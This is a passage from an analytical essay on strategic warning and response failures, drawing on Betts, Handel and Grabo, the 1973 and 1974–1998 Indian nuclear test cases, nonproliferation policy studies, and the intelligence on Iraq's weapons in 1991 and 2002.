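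By 1980 Betts was complaining that scholars had concentrated on collecting better warnings, when the harder problem was getting governments to act on the ample warnings they already had. He wanted scholars to compare cases rather than build theories from single ones, and to treat surprise as a matter of degree, as Ikani later did by grading it. He put the thesis in its strongest form in *Surprise Attack* (1982), arguing that surprise attacks happen because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them.

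The Yom Kippur War does not fully support Betts's thesis. Copple describes how Israeli intelligence held to what insiders called "the Concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, therefore watched Egyptian airfields and judged that Egypt would not be ready before the winter. Egypt planned to send ground troops across the Suez Canal under cover of an annual exercise. Two days before the attack, Israeli analysts learned that Egypt was sending 20,000 reservists home. Israel had counted on 48 hours' notice to mobilise, but it called up part of its reserves only on the morning of the war.

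Israel's leaders had therefore received the wrong estimate, so the case was mainly a warning failure. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, gave most of the blame to Zeira and the head of his research department. Shlaim (1976) thought in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* that the commission had separated signals from noise more clearly than anyone could have at the time. Betts could still reply that analysts and leaders shared the Concept, and that this is what he meant by calling the two kinds of failure inseparable.

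### Why a reckless plan can succeed

The 1973 war drew Michael Handel, among other scholars, into the study of surprise (Military Strategy Magazine, *Michael Handel, October 7 and the Theory of Surprise*). He paid more attention to what the attacker wants than Wohlstetter had. In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977), he argued that a government with more information does not necessarily suffer fewer surprises. The noise comes partly from the enemy's deception, partly from other events in the world, and partly from the defender's own assumptions.

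Handel's best-known contribution is a paradox about risk, which CHDS, a homeland security centre at the US Naval Postgraduate School, teaches as "Handel's risk paradox". When an attack looks too dangerous for the attacker, the defender concludes that nobody would try it and does not prepare. This makes the attack less dangerous. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, knew that Israel's forces were stronger than his, and Israeli leaders took this as a reason to think that he would not attack. But Sadat could gain politically from a war without winning it. Handel concluded that a government's decision to start a war does not always follow from its relative strength, so a defender should not treat a plan's weakness as good evidence that the enemy will not try it.

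Because of his pessimism, Handel advised armies to base their plans on having no warning time. He argued that when in doubt, it is always safer to mobilise, even at very high cost, especially for a vulnerable country such as Israel.

### Warning as persuasion

Cynthia Grabo worked on strategic warning at the Defense Department for 30 years and was a senior researcher for the Watch Committee, which American agencies set up after North Korea attacked South Korea in June 1950. The committee reviewed signs of coming attacks for 25 years, usually weekly. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), she treats a warning as useless until it convinces someone who can act on it. She writes that the leader "must know that he has been warned" and must trust the people warning him.

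Agencies rarely issue one clear and final warning. They send a series of reports and estimates over weeks or months, each with its own qualifications, and leaders may not notice when the series amounts to a warning. Leaders also see less of the detailed evidence than desk analysts do, so they probably rely more on what they already believe. They tend to assume that foreign leaders will behave as they would themselves, and to dismiss the prospect of an attack because it seems irrational to them.

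Grabo recommends that leaders ask for minority views. She argues that in almost every warning failure, somebody was right but did not get an adequate hearing, and that the minority was right more often than not. The second claim is weaker evidence than it appears, because when the majority is right there is usually no failure to study, and nobody has counted the dissenters who warned of attacks that never came.

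Grabo rejected the view that failures are inevitable, because the evidence had nearly always been there and people can learn from mistakes. Betts and Handel would have agreed about the evidence but not about how much people learn. Grabo accepted, however, that some warnings make no difference. For instance, no forecast would have let Czechoslovakia withstand the Soviet invasion of 1968, so it would be unfair to blame the outcome on poor intelligence.

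### False alarms and warnings that defeat themselves

Betts quotes a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues came to him every year predicting war, and he denied it each time. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right in almost every year, but he missed both world wars.

Leaders who receive many alarms learn to discount them. Grabo's example is the German attack on Western Europe, which Hitler repeatedly scheduled and then postponed in the first months of the Second World War, often at the last minute. The Dutch military attaché in Berlin had a source in German intelligence, the deputy to Wilhelm Canaris, its chief, and passed on warnings that were correct when he sent them. After so many postponements, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces when Germany attacked on 10 May 1940. A prolonged conflict has a similar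 effect. INSS observes that neither side in the Arab–Israeli conflict could stay fully alert constantly, so a routine set in and people stopped responding to alarms.

A correct warning can also look like a mistake if it prevents the attack. When analysts predict an attack and the victim mobilises, the enemy may see that surprise is lost and cancel. The prediction then turns out false, and the analysts lose credibility. Shlaim concluded that intelligence successes may be impossible to tell apart from failures. Usually nobody can check, because the enemy's reasons for not attacking are secret.

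Israel had such an alarm in May 1973. The Israeli command thought an attack more likely then than it did in October, but none came. Afterward David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, had less credibility when he challenged intelligence officers. Betts, who heard it from Handel, reports that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively against them. He therefore had little influence in October, when he was right. His colleagues could not tell from the quiet in May whether he had been wrong or Egypt had changed its mind.

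This history makes Handel's advice to mobilise when in doubt hard to act on. He warned governments not to relax their attention during frequent mobilisations, but he could not give them a dependable way to stay attentive.

### When is it rational to wait?

Whether a leader ought to act on a warning depends on more than the probability of the threat. Let p be that probability, L the loss if the threat arrives, e the share of the loss that action would avert, and C the cost of acting. A leader who wants to keep expected losses down should act when

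p × L × e > C

The action threshold is therefore C ÷ (L × e). Acting makes sense only if the probability of the threat is above that figure.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that 2 per cent of tense situations contain a real plan of attack. A warning system detects 80 per cent of real plans, but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the situations where there is no plan. Out of 1,000 such situations, the results would look like this:

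| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real plan of attack | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No plan | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the probability of attack from 2 per cent to about 14 per cent. The system is fairly accurate, but attacks are so rare that most of its alarms are false.

Suppose that an attack would do 100 units of damage, and that mobilising costs 10 units and would prevent half the damage. The threshold is 10 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 20 per cent. At a 14 per cent chance of attack, mobilising would save an expected 7 units and cost 10, so waiting is rational. If the government has an early step that prevents just as much damage but costs only 5 units, the threshold falls to 10 per cent and the government should act, even though the warning and the leader's belief in it are unchanged.

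Inaction after a warning therefore does not prove a response failure, unless a useful step was available at a cost that the probability justified.

Waiting for more evidence can help. In the example, a second alarm from an independent system of the same quality would raise the probability to about 57 per cent. But the two alarms may not be independent, and Grabo warns of "false confirmation", in which apparently separate reports come from the same source. A leader who waits for a convincing warning may also find that it is too late to act effectively. If mobilising could avert only a tenth of the loss by the time of the second alarm, the threshold would be 100 per cent, meaning that mobilising would only just be worthwhile even if the attack were certain.

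The threshold for acting can be very low when the possible loss is very large. Grabo thinks that if analysts in early December 1941 had put the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10 per cent, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet. That seems plausible, since moving ships costs little compared with losing them. Handel's rule about mobilising makes sense for similar reasons when a country's survival is at stake, but it can be ruinous as a general policy. A government that mobilised at all 114 alarms in the example would spend 1,140 units to avert losses of 800. If it took the cheaper step each time, it would spend 570.

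The drawbacks of acting on a warning are hard to measure, partly because a false alarm will lead people to ignore future warnings. Acting can also make an attack more or less likely. Grabo points out that a large mobilisation may deter an enemy who has not yet decided to attack, but may also provoke a pre-emptive strike. In a nuclear crisis, leaders might reasonably fear provoking a strike more than being surprised by one.

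Leaders' interests may differ from their country's. A former officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency argues in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that an official who acts on a false warning visibly damages their relationships and political capital, while one who ignores a true warning shares the blame with colleagues and predecessors. If that is right, response failures will sometimes occur because waiting is rational for officials even when the country would gain from action.

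### How clear were the ignored warnings?

Some later writers make a stronger claim than Betts did. According to Copple, Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett hold that American intelligence produced unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. They argue that presidents and defence officials failed to recognise these warnings because the warnings did not suit the other policies they were pursuing.

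There is reason to doubt this in two of the three cases. Grabo, who worked on warning at about that time, writes that the North Korean attack caught the intelligence agencies largely by surprise, though it surprised policymakers even more. Analysts also did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday. Copple is sceptical of the idea of unambiguous warning, having watched American military planners argue for more than 90 minutes without agreeing on what would count as one. Copple advises drawing up plans that work on ambiguous warning, which is close to what Handel recommended in 1977.

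The Cipher Brief's contributor also claims that analysis is rarely the bottleneck, and cites the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 as an example. But the misjudgement in that case, as in 1973, began with analysts. According to Copple, officials in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had seen a report of Hamas's plan and dismissed it as "aspirational" because they thought the operation was beyond Hamas's abilities.

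Critics also choose their cases knowing how they ended, which makes ignored warnings look more common than they were. In the invented example, leaders received 114 alarms, of which 98 were false, and they could not tell at the time which were real. A historian who studied only the 20 real plans of attack would find that the alarm had sounded before 16 of them, so leaders would seem to have wasted good warning four times out of five. Hindsight bias adds to the error by making those 16 alarms look more distinctive than they did at the time.

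Case studies over-represent failures, as Jervis complained. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence and Risk Management* (2008) makes the same criticism, and also objects that such research treats warning as the only way to manage risk. War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, introduces an interview with Betts by noting that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but attract less attention. A fair test of Betts's thesis would need to include alarms that no attack followed, such as the one in May 1973, and attacks that a timely response prevented. Prevented attacks are especially hard to find, for the reason Shlaim gave.

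Selection of this kind is a weaker defence for the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, because the forecast was public beforehand. American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead, and Washington believed them. The director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver a warning, and the United States declassified evidence unusually quickly. By 19 February, days before the first bombardment, Russian forces had set up field hospitals near the border.

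The Cipher Brief's contributor thinks that governments nevertheless did too little. They planned sanctions in advance, but they imposed the most important ones and substantially increased deliveries of lethal weapons only after Russian troops had crossed the border. The contributor contrasts this with a company that moved its staff in time, after its intelligence team forecast the start of the war to within 24 hours. But the company had an easier problem. Moving staff is cheap and protects them almost completely, whereas governments had to change Vladimir Putin's mind or strengthen a large country's defences within weeks, at some risk of provoking Russia.

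The criticism is also stronger for weapons than for sanctions. If governments had imposed their heaviest sanctions before an invasion, they could no longer have used the threat of them to deter one. Weapons would have been useful to Ukraine even if they had failed to deter Russia, so their late arrival is more plausibly a response failure, although nobody can show how much difference an earlier start would have made.

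## 1960s to 1998: nuclear programmes that were known about, and India's two surprises

A government that wants to stop another country from building nuclear weapons usually has more time than one facing an invasion. A weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants that are hard to hide, so leaders should have many chances to act on their analysts' warnings. The United States followed India's programme from the 1950s but did not foresee its tests of 1974 or 1998. It also knew a good deal about work towards a bomb in Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, but only South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure.

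### India's first test, May 1974

*U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) contains 40 American documents on the Indian programme, the earliest a CIA study from 1958. Business Insider India reports that in May 1964 the State Department's intelligence bureau noticed that India kept changing the fuel in its Canadian-supplied reactor at Trombay. Fuel that spends less time in a reactor yields plutonium better suited to bombs. The bureau concluded that India could begin developing weapons if it chose to, though there was no evidence that it had. That October, according to the Deccan Herald, US agencies rated the chances "better than even" that India would decide to build weapons within a few years. India did not decide to do so until the 1980s. In 1965 analysts foresaw that India might describe an underground test as peaceful.

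In late 1971 and early 1972, secret sources reported that India was about to test a nuclear device. Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* describes how US officials judged these reports. On 14 January 1972, the State Department's analysts wrote that India could easily test a device underground, for example in an abandoned mine, and that an effort to hide the preparations "may well succeed" because Washington had made collecting intelligence on the subject a fairly low priority. In June, Ryohei Murata, a Japanese diplomat, told the Americans that India had decided to test and would do so in the Thar Desert. He was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, but officials discounted his report because it was not his ministry's official view.

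In a formal estimate in August 1972, the agencies judged that India could test between a few days and a year after deciding to, and put the chances of such a decision at "roughly even". George Perkovich, a historian of the programme, conjectures that India had begun building the components that spring and that Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, approved the final preparations in September.

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had asked for a study of what an Indian nuclear test would mean. The State Department's *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156*, completed on 1 September 1972, described a test as a setback to efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. It recommended trying to avert or delay a test, but officials were not optimistic. Relations with India were so poor after Nixon sided with Pakistan in the 1971 war that officials expected visible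 American pressure to hasten a test. They also doubted that pressure from other countries would work. Sisco (1972), in *NSSM-156*, briefed the deputy secretary of state for a senior meeting planned for 4 October, but Burr found that the study sat neglected on Kissinger's desk. Nixon and Kissinger were preoccupied with Vietnam, Moscow and Beijing. They saw little value in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had come into force in 1970, and did not mind that India had refused to sign it.

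Intelligence reporting on the subject then declined, though some clues still came in. In April 1973 John Pinajian, who represented the US Atomic Energy Commission in India, told the American consul in Bombay that he could not get access to key people and facilities. He suspected that India had decided to test. A month later he got into the main research centre, but noticed that the staff responsible for experimental work were absent. In January 1974 the embassy in New Delhi nevertheless judged an early test less likely than in previous years, mainly because India's economy was in trouble. India exploded a device under the Thar Desert on 18 May.

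The Intelligence Community Staff's July postmortem, *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), blamed the low priority given to the Indian programme and poor communication between analysts and intelligence collectors. Each office had assumed that "the other guy" was responsible for finding hard evidence of India's intentions. Analysts had specifically requested satellite photographs, which Burr infers probably covered the Thar Desert, but never asked the photographic interpreters to examine them. The postmortem found no sense of urgency in the agencies and suggested that this might have reflected policymakers' attitudes.

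The investigators also criticised the 1972 estimate for "waffling judgments", arguing that its own findings supported odds of 60–40 in favour of a decision to test. The U.S. Embassy in New Delhi claimed in *Indian Nuclear Capability and Intentions* (1974), sent 12 days after the explosion, that the same estimate "looks very good in retrospect". Both opinions are possible because the estimate gave even odds, which no outcome could contradict. The investigators' correction was small, and they made it knowing what had happened. Odds of 60–40 might have persuaded somebody to have the photographs examined, but they would hardly have influenced a White House that had left the study unread or unused.

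The United States therefore had strategic warning of the 1974 test but no tactical warning. The immediate failure was in collection and analysis, but it began partly with the leaders, because the agencies did not look hard for something that no leader had asked about. This supports Betts's argument that intelligence failures and policy failures are hard to separate. The case for a response failure is weaker, because the officials who studied the options in 1972 doubted that any of them would work. Their analysis was still usable after the test, when the State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group* described the test's effect on other countries in almost the same words as the 1972 study.

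In January 1975 officials could list nine actions that the agencies had taken in response to the postmortem and other recent inquiries. But by October 1976 an internal review had concluded that the recommendations had had little effect, and that the people setting the agencies' priorities still did not know how much the country's leaders cared about proliferation.

### The tests that India did not carry out

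Indian scientists knew that the 1974 device was too crude to base a reliable arsenal on, and nearly every later prime minister came under pressure to test again. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) describes four occasions when India came close to testing or scientists sought a test.

| Date | Prime minister | What happened in India | What Washington knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 or 1983 | Indira Gandhi | She agreed to a test and changed her mind within 24 hours | Apparently nothing |
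| Late 1995 | P. V. Narasimha Rao | He let scientists prepare the site but held no test | Satellites showed the preparations, and American officials protested |
| May 1996 | Atal Bihari Vajpayee | He approved tests, then withdrew approval until a confidence vote, which he lost | Intelligence showed more activity, and officials protested, but they did not know that a device was in the shaft |
| October 1997 | I. K. Gujral | Scientists prepared devices, but he did not let them test | It is unclear when Washington found out |

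The Americans knew most about the 1995 episode, but they still struggled to interpret it. Emails that Burr published show analysts puzzling over cables that seemed to change shape between photographs of Pokhran, the test site in the Thar Desert. One analyst called the picture "clear as mud". Frank Wisner, the American ambassador, showed a satellite photograph to Rao's principal secretary and warned him that a test would backfire. President Clinton telephoned Rao, who promised only that India would act responsibly.

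Many observers credited this pressure with stopping a test, though it is unclear whether Rao meant to hold one. He was under attack from the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that wanted India to have nuclear weapons, and he was ambivalent about them himself. In January 1996 a State Department analyst wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare but never authorise them to go ahead. Burr thinks this is what happened. If so, the American protest may have reinforced a decision Rao had already made, and officials were wrong to treat the lack of a test as proof of their influence.

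The protest also showed the Indians what American satellites could see.

### India's second surprise, May 1998

The BJP fought the election of early 1998 on a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Vajpayee became prime minister on 19 March and, by Fair's account, decided on 8 April to test, two days after Pakistan had launched a new missile. That month Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, visited New Delhi and asked for restraint. Vajpayee told him that India would first carry out a strategic review, which could take years, and the home minister said that the party knew the difference between campaign rhetoric and government. On 13 April the CIA circulated a paper on the new government in which analysts barely mentioned nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent.

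India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. Its scientists had worked when no satellite was overhead and had hidden their activity much better than in 1995. The Pokhran test site had been busy for years, so the extra movement before the tests was slight. Satellites photographed evidence that could have given early warning, but nobody analysed it in time. In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence*, Tenet (1998) admitted, "We did not get it right. Period." Richard Shelby, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, called it "a colossal failure".

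George Tenet gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report is secret, but he explained his conclusions at a press conference on 2 June, and the Federation of American Scientists published the transcript (FAS, 1998). His main finding was that American officials had assumed Indian politicians would behave as they would themselves. They expected a party to drop its promises once in office and could not see why India would risk sanctions that would damage its economy. He said policymakers and the intelligence agencies shared this mindset, and that several foreign governments had not expected the tests either.

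Jeremiah also found that the agencies concentrated on hostile "rogue states" and on places where American troops were deployed, leaving too little attention for India. They collected many more images than they could examine, and only one analyst was regularly assigned to watch for an Indian test. Jeremiah's own team, which he acknowledged had the benefit of hindsight, needed ten analysts and about five days to piece together signs that something might be going on. When a reporter asked how much of the outcome was an American failure and how much was an Indian success at keeping a secret, he said the two were "about equal".

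He recommended that the agencies bring in outside experts when a country changes course, have people argue against the prevailing view, and have someone direct all the collection systems together. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, Best (1998) pointed out that two official reviews had made similar proposals in 1996. Congress had then passed a law giving the CIA director more power over the other agencies. But disputes over appointments delayed its implementation, and the first deputy responsible for coordinating the agencies was not confirmed until May 1998, the month of the tests.

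Richelson finds the inquiries of 1974 and 1998 "strikingly similar". Both times, photographs went unexamined, agencies did not coordinate, and Washington considered other subjects more important than the Indian programme. But lack of interest at the top explains less of the second failure, since Clinton had personally raised testing with two Indian prime ministers. Officials in 1998 were paying attention, but they thought they already knew whether India would test.

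### Was it only a tactical surprise?

Fair argues that the 1998 tests "should have been at best a tactical – not strategic – surprise". The BJP had stated its aims, and its leader had tried to carry out a test in 1996. That August, while out of office, he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy concluded that he and his party favoured a test and would not listen to American arguments against one.

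Fair also thinks that American officials misunderstood how India weighed the consequences of testing. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests was due for review in September 1999. Washington thought these agreements made the consequences of a test too severe for India to accept. Many Indian officials concluded that they should test soon, before the consequences became even more severe. When Fair interviewed American officials in 1999, they remembered India's anxiety about the 1999 deadline but played it down.

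An analyst going by the past record in April 1998 could reasonably have thought an Indian test unlikely that spring. Each time India was known to have considered a test since 1974, it had not gone ahead. All the main Indian parties wanted to keep the nuclear option open, so the manifesto was less distinctive than it now looks, and Vajpayee was a moderate by his party's standards. Analysts at the Livermore weapons laboratory also doubted that India's scientists would risk an embarrassing failure.

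But the past record was a poor guide. Indira Gandhi, Rao and Gujral had each decided against testing, whereas Vajpayee had approved tests in 1996 and withdrew his approval only because his government was about to fall. By the end of March 1998 he had won a confidence vote, which removed that obstacle. It is not clear how much Washington knew about his 1996 decision, but Wisner's conversation with him and the activity at Pokhran both suggested that he was willing to test.

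Fair is therefore right about what officials should have expected, but not about what they did expect. One State Department official told her that the surprise was "tactical, but not strategic", and a defence official recalled that the American ambassador to India had warned of a possible test within about a year. Others said that nobody had believed India had any incentive to test. The evidence for a strategic warning was available, but the government as a whole never drew that conclusion, and the CIA's paper of 13 April supported the opposite one. This makes 1998 a warning failure, even if individual officials judged the situation correctly.

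### Could a timely warning have stopped it?

Pike argued in *A Major Intelligence Failure*, soon after the tests, that with adequate warning the US government might have persuaded India not to go ahead, as earlier warnings had discouraged other tests. Jeremiah agreed that American diplomacy had "probably averted" a test in 1995–96. But when a reporter asked whether better intelligence could have helped prevent the 1998 tests too, he said "no", giving this as his personal opinion. Best wrote that foreknowledge would not necessarily have been enough to prevent the tests.

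All of them had a stake in this question. Pike's organisation wanted the government to create a new agency for this kind of intelligence, and his argument supported that proposal. Jeremiah was reporting to the head of the CIA, which would look less culpable if its mistake had made no difference. The officials who told Fair that Washington had too little leverage were defending their own record.

Two pieces of evidence from outside this dispute favour the pessimists. In December 1995 Robert Rochlin, a scientist at the US arms control agency, wrote that if Rao had decided to test, the United States did not have enough leverage to reverse the decision alone and would need all the major powers to intervene together. The second piece of evidence is from May 1998, when the United States had warning that Pakistan was preparing to test. The Northeast Asia Peace and Security Network's *Pentagon Spokesman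 Daily Briefing May 28* (1998) reports that the United States watched the preparations "very, very closely" and that Clinton was in touch with Pakistan's prime minister about five times, but Pakistan tested anyway. The comparison with India is imperfect because Pakistan was answering a rival's test and had a stronger reason to go ahead. However, the most promising precedent for American pressure, from 1995, is also uncertain, because Rao may never have intended to test.

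A warning can be useful even if it cannot prevent the event. Fair's strongest criticism is that the United States had no plan for dealing with either country after an Indian test. Officials had run many exercises on how an India-Pakistan conflict might escalate, but those she interviewed knew of none on how to respond if India tested. Seventeen days passed between India's first explosions and Pakistan's. With a plan, Washington could have offered Pakistan reassurance at once instead of improvising. Nobody can show that this would have restrained Pakistan, but preparing would have taken little effort and did not require knowing the date of the test.

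### When the warnings were good

India's tests surprised the United States, but in other cases the problem was often what leaders did with accurate reports. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) summarises "Speaking Truth to Nonproliferation", a two-year project on this question. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington group that Sokolski directs, sponsored the project. The summary appeared in March 2019 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal.

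More than 50 people took part, including academics and serving and retired senior policymakers and intelligence officers. They examined eight cases: the nuclear programmes of India, Pakistan, Israel, Taiwan, South Korea and Libya, and rocket programmes in Argentina and South Africa. For each case, an academic historian wrote an account from open sources, and former officials who had worked on the case then criticised it. The organisers filled some gaps with private interviews. They wanted to know when intelligence had led to action and, where it had not, why.

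Sokolski reports that the absence of effective action was "rarely due to a lack of timely intelligence". More often, leaders had good intelligence but set it aside because they considered something else more urgent or saw nothing useful to do. He also blames the intelligence agencies, which seldom pressed their case because they wanted to stay out of policy and protect their sources. This made it easier for leaders to ignore them.

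Sokolski's most striking example is Israel. According to the project, American agencies had considerable evidence that Israelis had stolen between 100 and 300 pounds of weapons-grade uranium from a plant in Pennsylvania, that Israel had tested a nuclear device in violation of a treaty it had signed, and that it had repeatedly deceived American inspectors. These claims are disputed, and Sokolski does not give the evidence for them in his summary. If the project is right, leaders played down the evidence because acting on it would have interfered with other aims.

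American officials recognised Pakistan's nuclear ambition early. The State Department's *Pakistans Response to the Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), dated 3 June, said that Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the prime minister, hoped foreign technology would eventually give his country a nuclear option. Another intelligence assessment, in NonPro Archive's *India's Reactions to Nuclear Developments in Pakistan* (2023), describes Pakistan as pursuing a nuclear explosives programme and India as developing options for destroying Pakistan's facilities. Yet after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as a base for supporting the Afghan resistance. Intelligence agencies also withheld what they knew about A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, to protect their sources. Sokolski says this complicated early public discussion of the case.

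### Why Washington acted on South Korea and Taiwan

The response to South Korea was much quicker, partly because of what had happened over India. The State Department had denied that India used American heavy water, a material needed to run some reactors, in making its 1974 bomb. Congress discovered that India had used it, and in 1978 passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act over the department's objections. When evidence emerged in the late 1970s that South Korea intended to build nuclear weapons, officials did not want Congress to catch them out again. The White House almost immediately pressed South Korea to abandon the project.

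Sokolski traces the early action on Taiwan to Nixon's recognition of the People's Republic of China and the Taiwan Relations Act, which he says made Washington sensitive to any sign that Taiwan might seek a bomb. This chronology is shaky, because Nixon opened relations with Beijing but Jimmy Carter formally recognised it in 1979, and Congress passed the act later that year. The project also lists American efforts in the 1970s to stop Taiwan's secret weapons work, and the act came too late to explain most of them. Washington's wish for better relations with Beijing is a more convincing motive, because a Taiwanese bomb would have threatened Beijing directly.

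South Korea and Taiwan also depended on the United States for their security, so they had to take an American threat to reduce support seriously. In the 1980s, Pakistan and the United States depended on each other. India was never an American ally, and in 1998 it did not consider American technology and goodwill indispensable.

Non-proliferation also conflicted less with Washington's other aims in the cases where the US acted. Stopping Taiwan's programme helped US policy towards China, whereas punishing Pakistan would have hurt US policy in Afghanistan. Officials usually have an incentive to wait, but here the law and congressional scrutiny meant they faced personal consequences for inaction. Some of these conditions also held in the Argentine and South African rocket cases, where long-standing bans on trade and military aid gave officials tools they could use at once. Libya, the remaining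 case, belongs to the later history of nuclear diplomacy.

### How far to trust the finding

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center describes itself as nonpartisan, but it exists to warn about the spread of nuclear weapons, and Sokolski had worked on non-proliferation policy at the Defense Department. People with that commitment may be inclined to see it as a mistake when a leader puts another priority first. A president who valued the Afghan resistance above stopping Pakistan's bomb may have chosen badly, but that is different from refusing to believe a warning. The project's own description of the Israeli and Pakistani cases fits a deliberate trade-off at least as well as it fits an ignored warning.

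Participants' memories are another weak point. Former intelligence officers have reason to remember warning their leaders, and former policymakers to remember having no good options. Both accounts support the project's conclusion that the intelligence was adequate, which the CIA's own journal published. Written records and historians provided some check, but when Sokolski's summary appeared, only two of the eight histories had been published in some form. The other six were still in security review.

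The finding also rests on only eight cases, too few to support a general claim about frequency, and a study of programmes that officials remember well will tend to miss those that the agencies failed to notice. Sokolski concedes in a footnote that the agencies missed South African preparations for a nuclear test in 1977 and the early construction of a reactor in Syria. In the case of India, which is in his sample, the agencies knew about the programme for decades and provided timely intelligence about the capability, but twice failed to give notice of a test. The finding therefore holds much better for strategic warning, about a capability, than for tactical warning, about a test.

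It also combines two different reasons for doing nothing. Sokolski accepts that leaders sometimes concluded, "rightly or wrongly", that they had no strong means of stopping a programme, including those of Israel, India and Pakistan once they were fully under way. If the leaders were right, there was no response failure at that point, and any failure would have come earlier, before the programmes were so far advanced.

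### The argument for acting early

Sokolski argues that officials should make judgements while the evidence is still incomplete and take modest steps before only drastic ones remain. Stopping the sale of a plant that extracts plutonium is much easier than bombing the plant once it has opened. Officials can also justify a modest early step on weaker evidence.

South Korea and Taiwan seem to support him, but both were unusually dependent on the United States. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether American pressure worked because it came early or because it came from a protector. The project's list of early actions also includes John F. Kennedy's attempts to block Israel's programme and American efforts in the 1970s to keep Pakistan from getting plutonium technology, but both countries built the bomb anyway. Early action may still have delayed them, but the summary does not estimate by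 how much.

Small steps can also backfire. American officials in 1972 thought that open pressure would push India towards a test, and Fair believes that the tightening of international rules in the 1990s did help to push it there. A government can also act too early. One that had acted on the "better than even" odds in the October 1964 estimate would have been responding to a decision that India did not take for almost two decades. In dealing with a country in India's position, the most defensible early measure may have been a plan for the days after a test, which Fair found missing in 1998. It would have been useful whenever the test came, and preparing it quietly would not have given India another reason to hold one.

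## 1990 to 2017: Iraq, Libya, Syria, North Korea and the reforms

Sokolski's argument for acting early assumes that analysts will offer a judgement before they are certain and that leaders will trust it. Between 1990 and 2017, the willingness of analysts to judge and of leaders to trust them depended heavily on the last big intelligence mistake. Analysts tended to be quicker to see the next weapons programme if they had just missed one, and slower if they had just wrongly concluded that one existed.

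### Two opposite errors over Iraq

When American aircraft began bombing Iraq in January 1991, their target list had two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later identified more than 20. They also found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the Manhattan Project had used and that Western specialists thought obsolete. Intelligence agencies had badly underestimated the programme. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), who studied it in newly available records, thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait and provoked the war that stopped the programme.

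Iraq went on deceiving the inspectors. After Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq admitted to far more biological weapons work than it had declared. Inspectors left in December 1998, after which the agencies had very little direct evidence.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgement, for senators who were about to vote on war. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear question. After the invasion of March 2003, American search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear weapons work after 1991.

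One important source was an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who described mobile factories for germ weapons. German intelligence ran him, so the Americans could not easily vet him themselves. According to Hansen, officials still had serious doubts about his reliability when Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented his claims to the UN Security Council. Saddam also contributed to the mistake. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) notes that he was deliberately vague about his weapons to deter Iran.

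The failure of 1991 made the error of 2002 easier to make. Iraq had hidden a large programme before, so analysts could treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment, and no search could prove them wrong. Jervis argued in a book on the case that careful analysts with the same evidence should have been much less certain, but would probably still have thought that Iraq had some of these weapons. By that standard, which seems fair, the agencies' worst fault was being too certain.

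### What the official inquiry found about pressure

President George W. Bush appointed a commission in February 2004 under Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator. It found that the intelligence agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. The commission blamed poor collection, serious errors in analysis, and a failure to tell readers how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. The last is a break in communication, because a president who reads that Iraq has germ weapons cannot tell whether someone saw them or analysts inferred them.

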